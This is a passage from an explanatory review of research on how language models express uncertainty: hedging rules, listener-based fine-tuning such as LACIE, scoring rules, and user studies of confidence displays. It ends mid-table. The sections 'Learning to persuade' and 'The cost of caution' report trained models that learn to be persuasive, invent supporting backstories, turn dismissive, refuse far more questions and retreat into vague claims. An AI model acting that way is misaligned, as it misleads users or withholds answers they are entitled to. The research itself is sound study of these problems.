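The first group saw no hedges. For the second, the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew the correct pieces. For the third, they decided where to hedge by using a threshold on the model's own uncertainty. To measure that uncertainty, they asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that each available piece was correct and computed the entropy of those probabilities, which is 0 if all the probability is on one piece and rises as the probability spreads over more pieces.

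A message in the third group contained a hedge if the entropy exceeded 1.34 nats, which is the entropy of an even split among about four pieces. Poelitz and colleagues chose this threshold so that hedges would be about as common as the model's errors across the full set of moves, and they did not tune it on readers' ratings.

| Messages | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Average rating of right moves minus wrong ones (points out of 100) |
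|---|---|---|---|
| Description, no hedges | 78.6% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| Description, hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 27.7 |
| Description, hedges by the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 8.8 |

Hedges on known errors significantly reduced acceptance of wrong moves. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty did not help, and participants who saw them were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than those who saw no hedges. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges "can do more harm than good", but the differences in ratings (p = 0.09) and acceptance (p = 0.14) were not statistically significant.

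The third group's hedges failed because they carried almost no information about which moves were right. The model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.5 in this experiment. About 64% of all moves were wrong, compared with 69% of hedged moves. Participants responded to the hedges anyway. They accepted 49% of the right moves that were hedged, while the group without hedges accepted 87% of the same moves.

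This result doesn't contradict the simulation, in which the models' internal confidence had AUCs of about 0.75 or higher. But it means developers should check how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones before using it to choose the wording. If the confidence separates them poorly, readers will doubt right answers about as often as wrong ones.

Other live experiments cover only part of the question. Kim and colleagues showed readers medical answers with hedges, but placed the hedges at random. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, well-calibrated confidence scores improved the decisions of 184 people solving logic puzzles with an AI's help, but the confidence was shown as a score, not through the wording of an explanation.

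No published experiment appears to have given people factual answers whose wording was matched to the model's token probabilities from the start. A good experiment would set the probability thresholds for each wording in advance, then randomly assign people to see default explanations, explanations with hedges matched to the probabilities, or explanations with the same number of hedges placed at random.

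### What the rule requires in practice

For multiple-choice questions, the rule needs two prompts per answer, one to get the answer and its probability, and another to get the explanation. Short-answer questions need a third prompt, because getting P(True) requires asking the model a separate question. The rewriting method from Experiment 3 also adds a prompt. Each prompt adds time and expense, and the explanation can't start until the system has the confidence score.

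The rule also needs a usable score, and many of the newest commercial models don't provide token probabilities. Poelitz and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5, which is one reason they asked models to state their uncertainty. But stated confidence is not a direct replacement. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that it is more closely related to whether a model stands by an answer than to whether the answer is right. Developers who switch to stated confidence would need to set new thresholds and check that the new score still identifies errors.

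Even when token probabilities are available, thresholds chosen for one model may not suit another. At a confidence of 0.60, the rule selects "not sure" for GPT-3.5 and "somewhat sure" for PaLM2. The best thresholds depend on how well calibrated the model is and how readers interpret the phrases, so choosing them requires readers' ratings as well as an answer key. They may also depend on the mix of questions. The experiments used equal shares of high- and low-confidence trivia answers, but in ordinary use most easy trivia answers would probably get "I am sure".

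Better thresholds can't make up for internal confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well. Yona and colleagues report that, in published tests on realistic factual questions, models' confidence typically has an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. Some wrong answers will therefore have high confidence, and the rule will put "I am sure" in front of them. That could do more damage than a default explanation, because readers are more likely to believe an answer that begins with that phrase.

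Letting the model decide when to hedge is simpler, but the wording then gives users much less information about whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. When the researchers sorted the wording into three levels of certainty, those levels separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56. In the earlier illustration, three phrases chosen by a model's confidence had an AUC of 0.72, though real models and questions would give different values.

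Longer answers are harder to handle, because one phrase at the start can't show which of several claims is doubtful. A system could score each claim separately and hedge those with low scores, but Steyvers and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and short answers, leaving longer ones to future research. They also suggest looking for a single-step way to produce explanations that match the model's confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) attempts this by training a model on responses whose hedges already match its confidence.

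## Training models on how listeners understand them

The threshold rule chooses a phrase to fit the model's confidence, but readers often don't take the phrase as intended. The same hedge can mean a 20% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another. Some researchers have therefore trained models on how a listener responds to their answers. The training favours answers that lead the listener to believe what is right and doubt what is wrong. It doesn't prescribe any wording, so a hedge, a percentage or an extra detail matters only for its effect on the listener. The listener is usually another language model, because people would take a long time to judge tens of thousands of answers.

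### A speaker and a simulated listener

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) created training data from a game between two models. The speaker, a small open-weight model called Mistral-7B, answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, in a sentence or two. The researchers prompted it to make its wording reflect its confidence. They then extracted the short answer from each response and marked it against an answer key.

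The listener was also Mistral-7B. The researchers prompted it to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept a response if it sounded confident. They also blanked out the answer itself, because the listener otherwise accepted most responses from a copy of the same model. The listener returned a probability of accepting each response, and the researchers counted any value above the median of 0.66 as acceptance.

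An answer can be right or wrong, and the listener can accept or reject it. The invented responses below show how LACIE ranks these four cases when the question is which city hosted the 1952 Summer Olympics. The correct answer is Helsinki.

| Response | Answer | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was Helsinki, no question." | Right | Accepts | Joint best |
| "Oslo, perhaps, but I'm guessing." | Wrong | Rejects | Joint best |
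| "Helsinki, perhaps, but I'm guessing." | Right | Rejects | Third |
| "It was Oslo, no question." | Wrong | Accepts | Worst |

The ranking treats a wrong answer that the listener believes as worse than a right answer that the listener doubts. The four cases form six pairs, one of which is a tie. The researchers collected 2,757 examples of each of the other five, or 13,785 pairs in total. They fine-tuned the speaker with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

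The model learns from the pairs when to hedge. If all ten responses to a question give the correct answer, Helsinki, they differ only in wording, and the preferred response in every pair is the confident one. If all ten give the wrong answer, Oslo, the preferred response is the doubtful one. To do well on new questions, the model has to learn which kinds of question it tends to get right.

One kind of training pair ranks a doubtful wrong answer above a doubtful right one, which by itself would train the model to prefer the wrong answer. Pairs that favour right answers seem to have offset this. Before training, Mistral-7B was right on 59% of the questions it attempted, and afterwards on 60%.

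### LACIE's test on people

Training with a simulated listener raised the AUC of that listener's acceptance probabilities from 0.54 to 0.74, while training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58. But the same listener supplied both the training data and these scores, so what the speaker learned may work only on that listener.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore tested the answers on people. They chose 100 trivia questions, half of which the original model had answered correctly, and collected answers from the model before and after training. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk accepted or rejected each answer, which was presented as a teammate's. After the researchers removed questions whose answers the workers knew, 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one remained. They calculated the AUCs in the table from the acceptance rates.

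| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B after LACIE | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 0.70 |

The workers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, a significant drop, but almost as many right answers. Part of the drop may come from responses such as "I don't know", which are easy to reject. The trained model gave several of these in a sample the researchers coded by hand, and the original model gave none.

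The researchers screened the workers, which makes the result less general. To qualify, workers had to judge four obvious examples as the researchers expected, two confident and two unconfident, so someone who pays little attention to tone would probably have failed. The instructions also described a points system that matched LACIE's ranking, with 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −1 for accepting a wrong answer and −0.5 for rejecting a right one. Workers got the same instructions for both models, so the instructions can't explain the difference between the models, but readers with other priorities might have responded less strongly to the hedges.

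The points also show a limit of any accept-or-reject objective. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. Accepting it scores 2*p* − 1 points on average and rejecting it scores 1 − 1.5*p*, so accepting scores higher when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. A speaker trained on these points would do best by getting the listener to accept every answer above that threshold. It would gain no points by showing the listener that one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 99%.

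### Why a proper scoring rule favours honest probabilities

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model using readers' forecasts instead of whether readers accepted its answers. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. In their example, a doctor reads a model's clinical note and then judges which condition the patient has. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts. This definition works for a paragraph with many claims because it doesn't require a single confidence score for the whole text.

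The reward comes from a scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecast points once the answer is known. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect the most points only by reporting the true probabilities. Band and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A is right with probability *p*, and the reader gives it a probability of *q*. The expected reward is

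$$p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The expected score's slope with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. If *p* is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 scores −0.673 on average. A forecast of 0.5 scores −0.693, and a forecast of 0.9 scores −0.984 because the heavy penalties for confident mistakes outweigh the gains.

Some rules that look fair lack this property. If the reward were the probability given to the correct answer, the expected reward would be 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This is largest when *q* is 1, so training would push the model to make readers certain of any answer that was more likely right than wrong.

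With more than two answers, the advantage of an honest forecast *p* over any other forecast *q* is

$$\sum_y p_y\ln p_y-\sum_y p_y\ln q_y=\sum_y p_y\ln\frac{p_y}{q_y}\ge 0$$

and it is zero only if the two forecasts are identical. The rule also rewards knowledge. An honest forecast earns −0.325 on average when *p* is 0.9, compared with −0.673 when *p* is 0.6.

These formulas use the reader's forecast, so the model also has to learn how the reader interprets words. If the reader takes "likely" to mean 75% and the answer has only a 60% chance of being right, a slightly weaker phrase will get a higher reward on average. The model can learn this from the rewards, without anyone writing a table of phrases and probabilities.

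### From sampled paragraphs to rewarded ones

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote eight paragraphs about each topic, and Anthropic's Claude 2 merged them into one, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim recurred. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on these summaries so that it would start to express uncertainty. In the second stage, the model wrote new paragraphs and received the logarithmic reward for the reader's forecasts.

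Calling Claude for every forecast would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate it. One listed the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. Nothing forced these probabilities to add up to 1, so a paragraph that led the second model to give three competing answers 0.9 each would have earned a reward of ln 0.9 if any of them was right. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted from the reward five times the distance between the sum and 1, which is 5 × 1.7 = 8.5 in this example. They also penalised text that strayed far from what the model would have written after the summary stage, and used Claude's forecasts to choose the final version of the model.

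They then had people read paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions and give their confidence in the answer each paragraph suggested. For comparison, the readers also saw paragraphs from a version of Llama 2 that the researchers had trained only to be correct.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy | Readers' ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be correct | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After the summary stage | 57.4% | 0.163 |
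| After both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The readers' confidence after both stages also covered a wide range, so the low expected calibration error (ECE) did not come from readers giving every answer the same rating.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit for ordinary readers. Readers who are completely certain of every answer have an ECE of 0.404 if 59.6% of the answers are right. The readers in this comparison were told to take the paragraphs literally and ignore what they knew. In the multiple-choice experiments with default explanations, average ratings were probably in the seventies. Ordinary readers would have started with a smaller error, leaving less room for improvement.

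The readers were also unusually careful. Of 117 workers who tried a sample task, 32 gave the expected response, and the best 15 in an hour-long test went on to the main task. The researchers later dropped five of the 15, along with their ratings, for agreeing too little with Claude. Many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, so the experiment mainly shows that attentive people can read probabilities from a paragraph and that those probabilities were fairly accurate.

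Band and colleagues also tested the model on other topics, with Claude as the reader. After both training stages, the model's ECE was 0.108 on the original kind of trivia and 0.088 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical questions. The version trained only for correctness had a higher ECE on every set, reaching 0.620 on the biomedical questions. The gains therefore transferred to other topics, but a reader of the biomedical paragraphs would still have been badly calibrated.

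The training also improved the model's calibration when writing biographies, which it had not been trained to do. The ECE for individual claims was 0.266, compared with 0.601 for the version trained only for correctness.

### Fine-tuning without a listener

LACIE and the work by Band and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. Two later methods used newer models and did not include a listener in training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* presents Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which uses a fixed table of hedges based on research into how people interpret them. For example, "likely" means a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70. The model answers each training question ten times, and its confidence in an answer is the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. A second model adds the matching hedge to the sentence, and the researchers fine-tune the original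 model on the hedged answers.

On questions about little-known people and works, this raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 is roughly the score of a model that never hedges. Asking the original model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The gain carried over to two other sets of factual questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. GPT-5 judged how certain the wording sounded, so the scores don't measure how people would respond.

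Faithful hedges can still mislead, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer every time. To correct for this, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, also sampled several answers to each question, but then used an answer key to measure how often answers with a given level of agreement were right. If answers that recurred in nine of ten samples were right 65% of the time, for example, the model would learn to state a confidence of about 0.65 for them. No listener took part in training or testing. The researchers compared the model's stated confidence with the correctness of its answers.

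They also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on the raw level of agreement, as in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Its AUC was about the same as with the correction, but its ECE on the three kinds of training question was 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* defends the uncorrected target because it needs no answer key and reflects what the model's own samples imply, but someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the corrected number.

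The correction depends on the questions used to fit it, so testing it on new subjects is more demanding. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained GPT-4.1 mini on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, then tested it on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). They trained one version only to state its confidence, and another to also say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

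| Test questions | AUC, untrained | AUC, confidence only | AUC, both tasks | ECE, untrained | ECE, confidence only | ECE, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Discrimination improved on all three subjects. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA. The gains were much smaller than on familiar material, where AUC for mathematics rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.06.

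Training a model only to state its confidence did not reliably make it better at comparing two questions, and training it only to compare questions did not reliably make its stated confidence more accurate. The researchers conclude that the model learned two separate skills. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1 mini at both, but it left Llama 3.1 70B worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

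### Rewriting the answer afterwards

Yeh and colleagues leave the model unchanged and edit its answers instead. A group of language models acts as the listener and estimates how confident each answer sounds. The method then adjusts the average estimate, *μ*, with two constants fitted to answers known to be right or wrong:

$$\mu'=\sigma\bigl(w\,\mathrm{logit}(\mu)+b\bigr)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and *σ* turns the result back into a probability. If *w* is 0.5 and *b* is −0.4, an answer that sounds 90% certain gets a target of about 67%. The method looks up hedges that convey roughly this much confidence, and another language model rewrites the answer with them.

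If *w* is positive, this adjustment keeps the answers in the same order, so it does little for default explanations, which nearly all sound sure. The method can instead start from token probabilities or agreement between repeated samples, which can separate answers that sound alike.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five families of models and three sets of questions. They report reductions of up to 58% in calibration error and up to 66% in a measure of how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. These largest improvements come from the same kinds of question used to fit the adjustment, so they don't show whether the method transfers to new tasks.

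### When people differ from the simulated listener

Both studies that trained models with a simulated listener also tested them with people, but selected people who read much as that listener did. LACIE selected workers who had shown they would judge by tone, and Band and colleagues removed readers who disagreed with Claude. Ordinary users may instead skim past a hedge, know something about the subject or distrust the system from the start.

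People also disagree about what a hedge means, and training with a single simulated reader doesn't account for this. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and half of readers take its hedge to mean 40% while the other half take it to mean 80%. The average logarithmic reward is −0.766, compared with −0.673 for a phrase that everyone takes to mean 60%. Training with a varied group of readers would therefore favour phrases that people agree on, while training with one reader who takes both phrases to mean 60% would reward them equally.

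### Learning to persuade

Rewarding a model when a listener believes its right answers can train it to be persuasive. Checking answers against an answer key limits the danger, because convincing the listener of a wrong answer lowers the reward. In ordinary preference training, a rater can approve a wrong answer because it is convincing.

But LACIE checked only the short final answer against the key, and its listener judged the tone of the rest, so an invented reason for a right answer could be rewarded as much as a true one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues observed that language models often add made-up backstories, such as a memory of seeing a film at the cinema. After training, their model included more details but was not rewarded for getting them right, so a reader could come away with a correct answer and a false reason for believing it.

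The trained model also learned to sound dismissive when its confidence was high. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December", stated 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers acknowledge that users may find this off-putting.

The protection also fails when there is no reliable answer key, as with contested medical questions. If raters decide which answers are correct, and confident wording sways them, the training will again reward persuasive answers.

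### The cost of caution

A model can avoid misleading anyone by refusing to answer. After LACIE training, Mistral-7B gave no answer to 25% of the trivia questions, up from 1%. Before training, it had answered a third of those questions correctly, so training removed about 17 wrong answers and 8 right ones per 100 questions asked. The base version of Llama 3 70B gave no answer to 33% of questions after training, and it lost proportionally more right answers, about 15 for every 17 that would have been wrong or missing.

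No training example showed the model declining to answer, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe this behaviour as emergent. They also note that preferring a right answer the listener rejects to a wrong answer the listener accepts may not suit every application. On TruthfulQA, the training raised Mistral-7B's truthfulness score from 0.27 to 0.55 but lowered its informativeness score from 0.99 to 0.90.

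A model can also avoid errors by making vague claims. After the summary stage alone, the biographies in the study by Band and colleagues were more accurate than those from the version trained only for correctness, which the researchers attribute to less precise claims. One biography expressed uncertainty about where the racing engineer Rory Byrne was born but certainty that he had had a "profound impact" on Formula 1 cars, a claim that is hard to get wrong and tells the reader little.

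Faithful Uncertainty Tuning can produce hedges that contradict the answer. On the questions about little-known people and works, 54% of the tuned OLMo2 13B's answers came with the hedge "impossible" or "almost impossible". A user who asked who directed the film *Two of Us* might read that it is almost impossible that Roger Michell did. The hedge may accurately reflect how rarely the model gave that name, but it doesn't give the user a best guess.

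Reported accuracy fell only from 23.6% to 21.9% after tuning, but it doesn't capture this problem. The test counted any response that contained the right name as correct, so a response that called the right answer "impossible" would still have counted.

LACIE training does not always make a model much more cautious. The chat version of Llama 3 70B, already trained to follow instructions, declined only 5% of questions after LACIE training, up from 2%. The AUC of the simulated listener's acceptance probabilities rose from 0.61 to 0.70. But the listener accepted only 87% of the model's correct answers, down from 98%.

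## Confidence displays, reliance and decisions

An interface can show a model's confidence beside the answer instead of in its wording, for example as a percentage, a label such as "high confidence" or a highlight on doubtful words. Different readers take the same hedge to mean different probabilities, and a percentage avoids this problem. But readers still have to work out what the percentage refers to, and an inaccurate score can mislead them, as the inflated percentages did in the experiment by Sun, Li and colleagues.

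### Percentages and labels

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several displays on 5,151 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and its answer was right or wrong. One group saw no display. The others each saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful.

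Participants rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.77 when the display indicated high confidence and 3.62 when it indicated low confidence. They averaged 3.78 for right answers and 3.63 for wrong ones. Each difference is only about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, the difference between right and wrong answers corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55, so participants could barely tell them apart.

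The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment measures how strongly people respond to a display, not whether an accurate display would help them. Participants responded weakly to the displays, and the effect of high versus low confidence did not differ reliably between percentages and the other formats. The design may have contributed to these results, because participants had no decision to make and each saw only one example, so they had no other score to compare it with.

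Before learning whether the answer was right, participants trusted the chatbot least when it showed a percentage, and significantly less than when it showed a label or source icons. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since many of the answers were wrong. After they learned whether it was right, the type of display made no detectable difference to their trust, as expected, since a confidence score is useful only to someone who doesn't yet know the answer.

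Trust also fell further after a high-confidence display than after a low-confidence one (by 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should err on the side of low confidence. But high confidence had raised trust beforehand, so part of the larger fall may only reflect the higher starting point.

In interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29, most said they preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. They disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer. Several people switched between meanings during their interviews.

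These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks 85% is the share of the text that is accurate will expect a mistake, while someone who thinks the system has checked the answer has little reason to check it themselves. A percentage is more precise than a hedge, but users need to be told what it measures.

### Whole answers, reasoning steps and single words

One score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail with no display at all. Their 192 participants lived in the United States, had no medical occupation and mostly had a university degree. Each answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them and wrong on the other four. Before deciding, participants could open links in the model's response or use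 a search panel beside it. All four groups read the same responses, but three of them also saw a display of the model's uncertainty:

- The output-level display was a bar showing a single uncertainty percentage that the model had stated for the whole response.
- The relation-level display was a diagram of the response's central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
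- The token-level display shaded individual words in red, with darker shades for less probable words.

For the token-level display, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each word, converted the average to a probability and subtracted it from 1. For example, if a word has two tokens with log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.5, the average is −0.3, the probability is 0.74 and the displayed uncertainty is 26%.

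| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Own answers correct | Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Output level | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Relation level | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Token level | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made participants significantly more or less accurate. Token-level highlights significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. A word's probability indicates how predictable it was in that sentence, not whether the sentence is true, so a fluent false statement may contain little red highlighting, which readers may find reassuring.

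Output- and relation-level displays significantly lowered participants' confidence in their own answers, but the token-level display did not. Some of the confidence they lost was probably unwarranted, since people without a display rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but were right only two-thirds of the time. Ratings on a five-point scale don't translate into probabilities, so they can't be used to determine whether calibration improved. In every group, participants were more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and the displays did not reliably change this difference.

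The displays had no significant effect on participants' confidence in the AI's answers, with group averages between 3.44 and 3.62 in the main analysis. However, an exploratory analysis in the same paper gives different averages and ranks the relation-level group highest instead of lowest, so these figures are uncertain.

The relation-level display also reduced checking. Participants who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for those without a display. They clicked fewer links too (0.32 compared with 0.56). The paper describes these figures as shares of questions, but they may be average numbers of clicks, because one confidence interval for link clicks runs to 103%.

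Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. The drop in searching may have done little harm, because the searches people skipped seem to have been mostly on questions the AI got right. People who saw the diagram searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. The second figure is almost the same as the overall rate for people without a display. A good display should lead people to check wrong answers more often than right ones. Even so, participants agreed with about half of the AI's wrong answers, with or without the diagram.

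The experiment does not isolate the effect of detail, because the three displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers obtained the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design, arguing that each level of detail needs its own method. They also left the scores uncalibrated, to reflect what current systems provide. Better scores might have helped, as they did with the logic puzzles in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*.

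### When doubt does not lead to a better answer

Readers who get better at judging which of a model's answers to believe may not give better answers themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants kept the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. Overall, participants were right on 51% of questions with GPT-3.5, which scored 52% on its own, and on 45% with PaLM2, which scored 47%.

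Participants had some sense of which answers were weak. The models' overall accuracy implies that about 52% of the answers they kept were right, compared with 39% of those they changed. Their replacements were right 33% of the time. That is better than the roughly 20% they would have got by picking randomly among the other three options (a third of the 61% of cases in which the model was wrong), but worse than the 39% they would have got by keeping the model's answers.

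Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, and let *k* be the probability that a person finds the right answer when the model is wrong. Changing the answer pays only if

$$(1-p)\,k>p,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p<\frac{k}{1+k}$$

For a reader who guesses among the three remaining options, *k* is 1/3 and the limit is 0.25. The model's normalised confidence in its chosen option never falls below this limit, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject has no reason to overrule a calibrated model, even when its low confidence is clearly displayed. In the opening example, option C has a 46% probability of being right, while a guess among the other three has only an 18% probability.

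In the experiments, *k* was roughly 0.33/0.61, or 0.54, on the questions where people changed the answer. With that much knowledge, changing an answer improves the chance of being right only when *p* is below about 0.35. Steyvers and colleagues found relatively few questions on which the models' confidence was below 0.4, so there was little to gain from changing answers. This explains why matching the wording to the model's confidence improved readers' estimates but not their own answers. Steyvers and colleagues likewise attribute this to participants' lack of accurate knowledge of their own.

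Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful when a person can check it, ask someone else or decline to answer. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 40% chance. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and abstaining scores zero. Accepting every answer earns an average of 0.30 points per question. Accepting only the answers with a 90% chance and abstaining on the rest raises the average to 0.40.

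Now suppose that each lookup deducts 0.3 points. Looking up every answer earns 0.70 points per question, and looking up only the weaker half earns 0.75. Most of the improvement comes from being able to look answers up, and knowing which ones to look up adds a little more. Knowing which ones to look up helps more when the deduction is larger. At 0.6 points per lookup, looking up every answer earns 0.40 and looking up only the weaker half earns 0.60.

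This account fits the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which first-person hedges seem to have raised accuracy by prompting people to search. People in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues could also search, but no display made them search significantly more often overall.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a model, while reliance is acting on its output. One can change without the other. Token-level highlights made people agree with the AI more often without measurably raising their stated confidence in it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) observed that trust fell but reliance did not measurably change.

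The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, who each edited two drafts of about 300 words written by Google's Gemini. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of the papers against possible criticism. Participants could ask a chatbot about the papers while editing. For one draft they used a standard interface, in which clicking a sentence in the chatbot's answer showed the source passage. For the other they used PaperTrail, which splits the chatbot's answers into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers. It also shows which claims lack support and which relevant claims the answer left out. Like a confidence display, PaperTrail is meant to show readers where an answer is weak, but it displays evidence rather than the model's confidence.

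Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the standard interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a significant difference (p = 0.015). To measure reliance, the researchers compared the original draft *x* with the edited text *y*:

$$R=1-\frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

Here *d* is the smallest number of words one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and |*x*| and |*y*| are the lengths of the texts, leaving out most common function words. A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The average was 0.73 with the standard interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

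Over half the participants mentioned a lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and the chatbot was slow to respond. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

A simple model shows how a person can lose trust and still behave the same way. Suppose checking an answer costs *c* and always reveals an error, while relying on a wrong answer costs *L*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, relying on it unchecked costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Checking is worthwhile only if

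$$(1-p)\,L>c,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p<1-\frac{c}{L}$$

If an error is ten times as bad as having to check, a person should check every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. If time pressure makes an error only twice as bad as checking, the threshold falls to 50%. When perceived confidence drops from 80% to 60%, the person still checks in the first case and still doesn't in the second. The drop changes whether the person checks only if an error is between 2.5 and 5 times as bad as checking.

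The results are weak evidence that reliance stayed the same. With only 26 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in either direction. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some of them for finishing quickly without using the tools. Those who finished quickly may have been among the people who relied on the draft most.

The reliance score doesn't show whether reliance was justified, either. Someone who checks a correct paragraph and leaves it unchanged gets the same score as someone who never reads it. PaperTrail also annotated the chatbot's answers but not the draft, so participants had to apply any doubts about the answers to the draft themselves.

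### When calibrated confidence is not the best display

Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) and Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) studied classifiers, which are models that choose from a fixed set of labels. They argue that showing people calibrated confidence does not necessarily lead to the best joint decisions by a person and a model. Two invented examples show how this can happen.

In the first, a person gives the model's confidence too little weight. A question has two possible answers, A and B, which start out equally likely. The person's own knowledge suggests a 30% chance that A is right, and the model's calibrated confidence in A is 80%. If the two estimates rest on independent evidence, multiplying their odds combines them correctly. This gives odds of 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, or a 63% chance that A is right.

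Suppose the person instead counts the model's evidence at half strength, which amounts to taking the square root of its odds. The result is 3/7 × 2 = 6/7, or 46%, and the person chooses B. If the interface had shown 94% instead of 80%, the same person would have arrived at 63% and chosen A. In general, if people give the model's evidence a weight of *w*, the displayed confidence *s* that corrects for this is

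$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/w}$$

where *p* is the calibrated confidence. When *w* is below 1, the display has to exaggerate. When people give the model too much weight, it has to understate. With a weight of 2, an answer with an 80% chance of being right should come with a display of 67%.

The second example concerns what the person already knows. Suppose a model shows a confidence of either 0.6 or 0.8, and the person finds half the answers at each level plausible. The table shows how often the answers are right.

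| Confidence shown | Answers the person finds plausible | Answers the person finds implausible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% right | 30% right |
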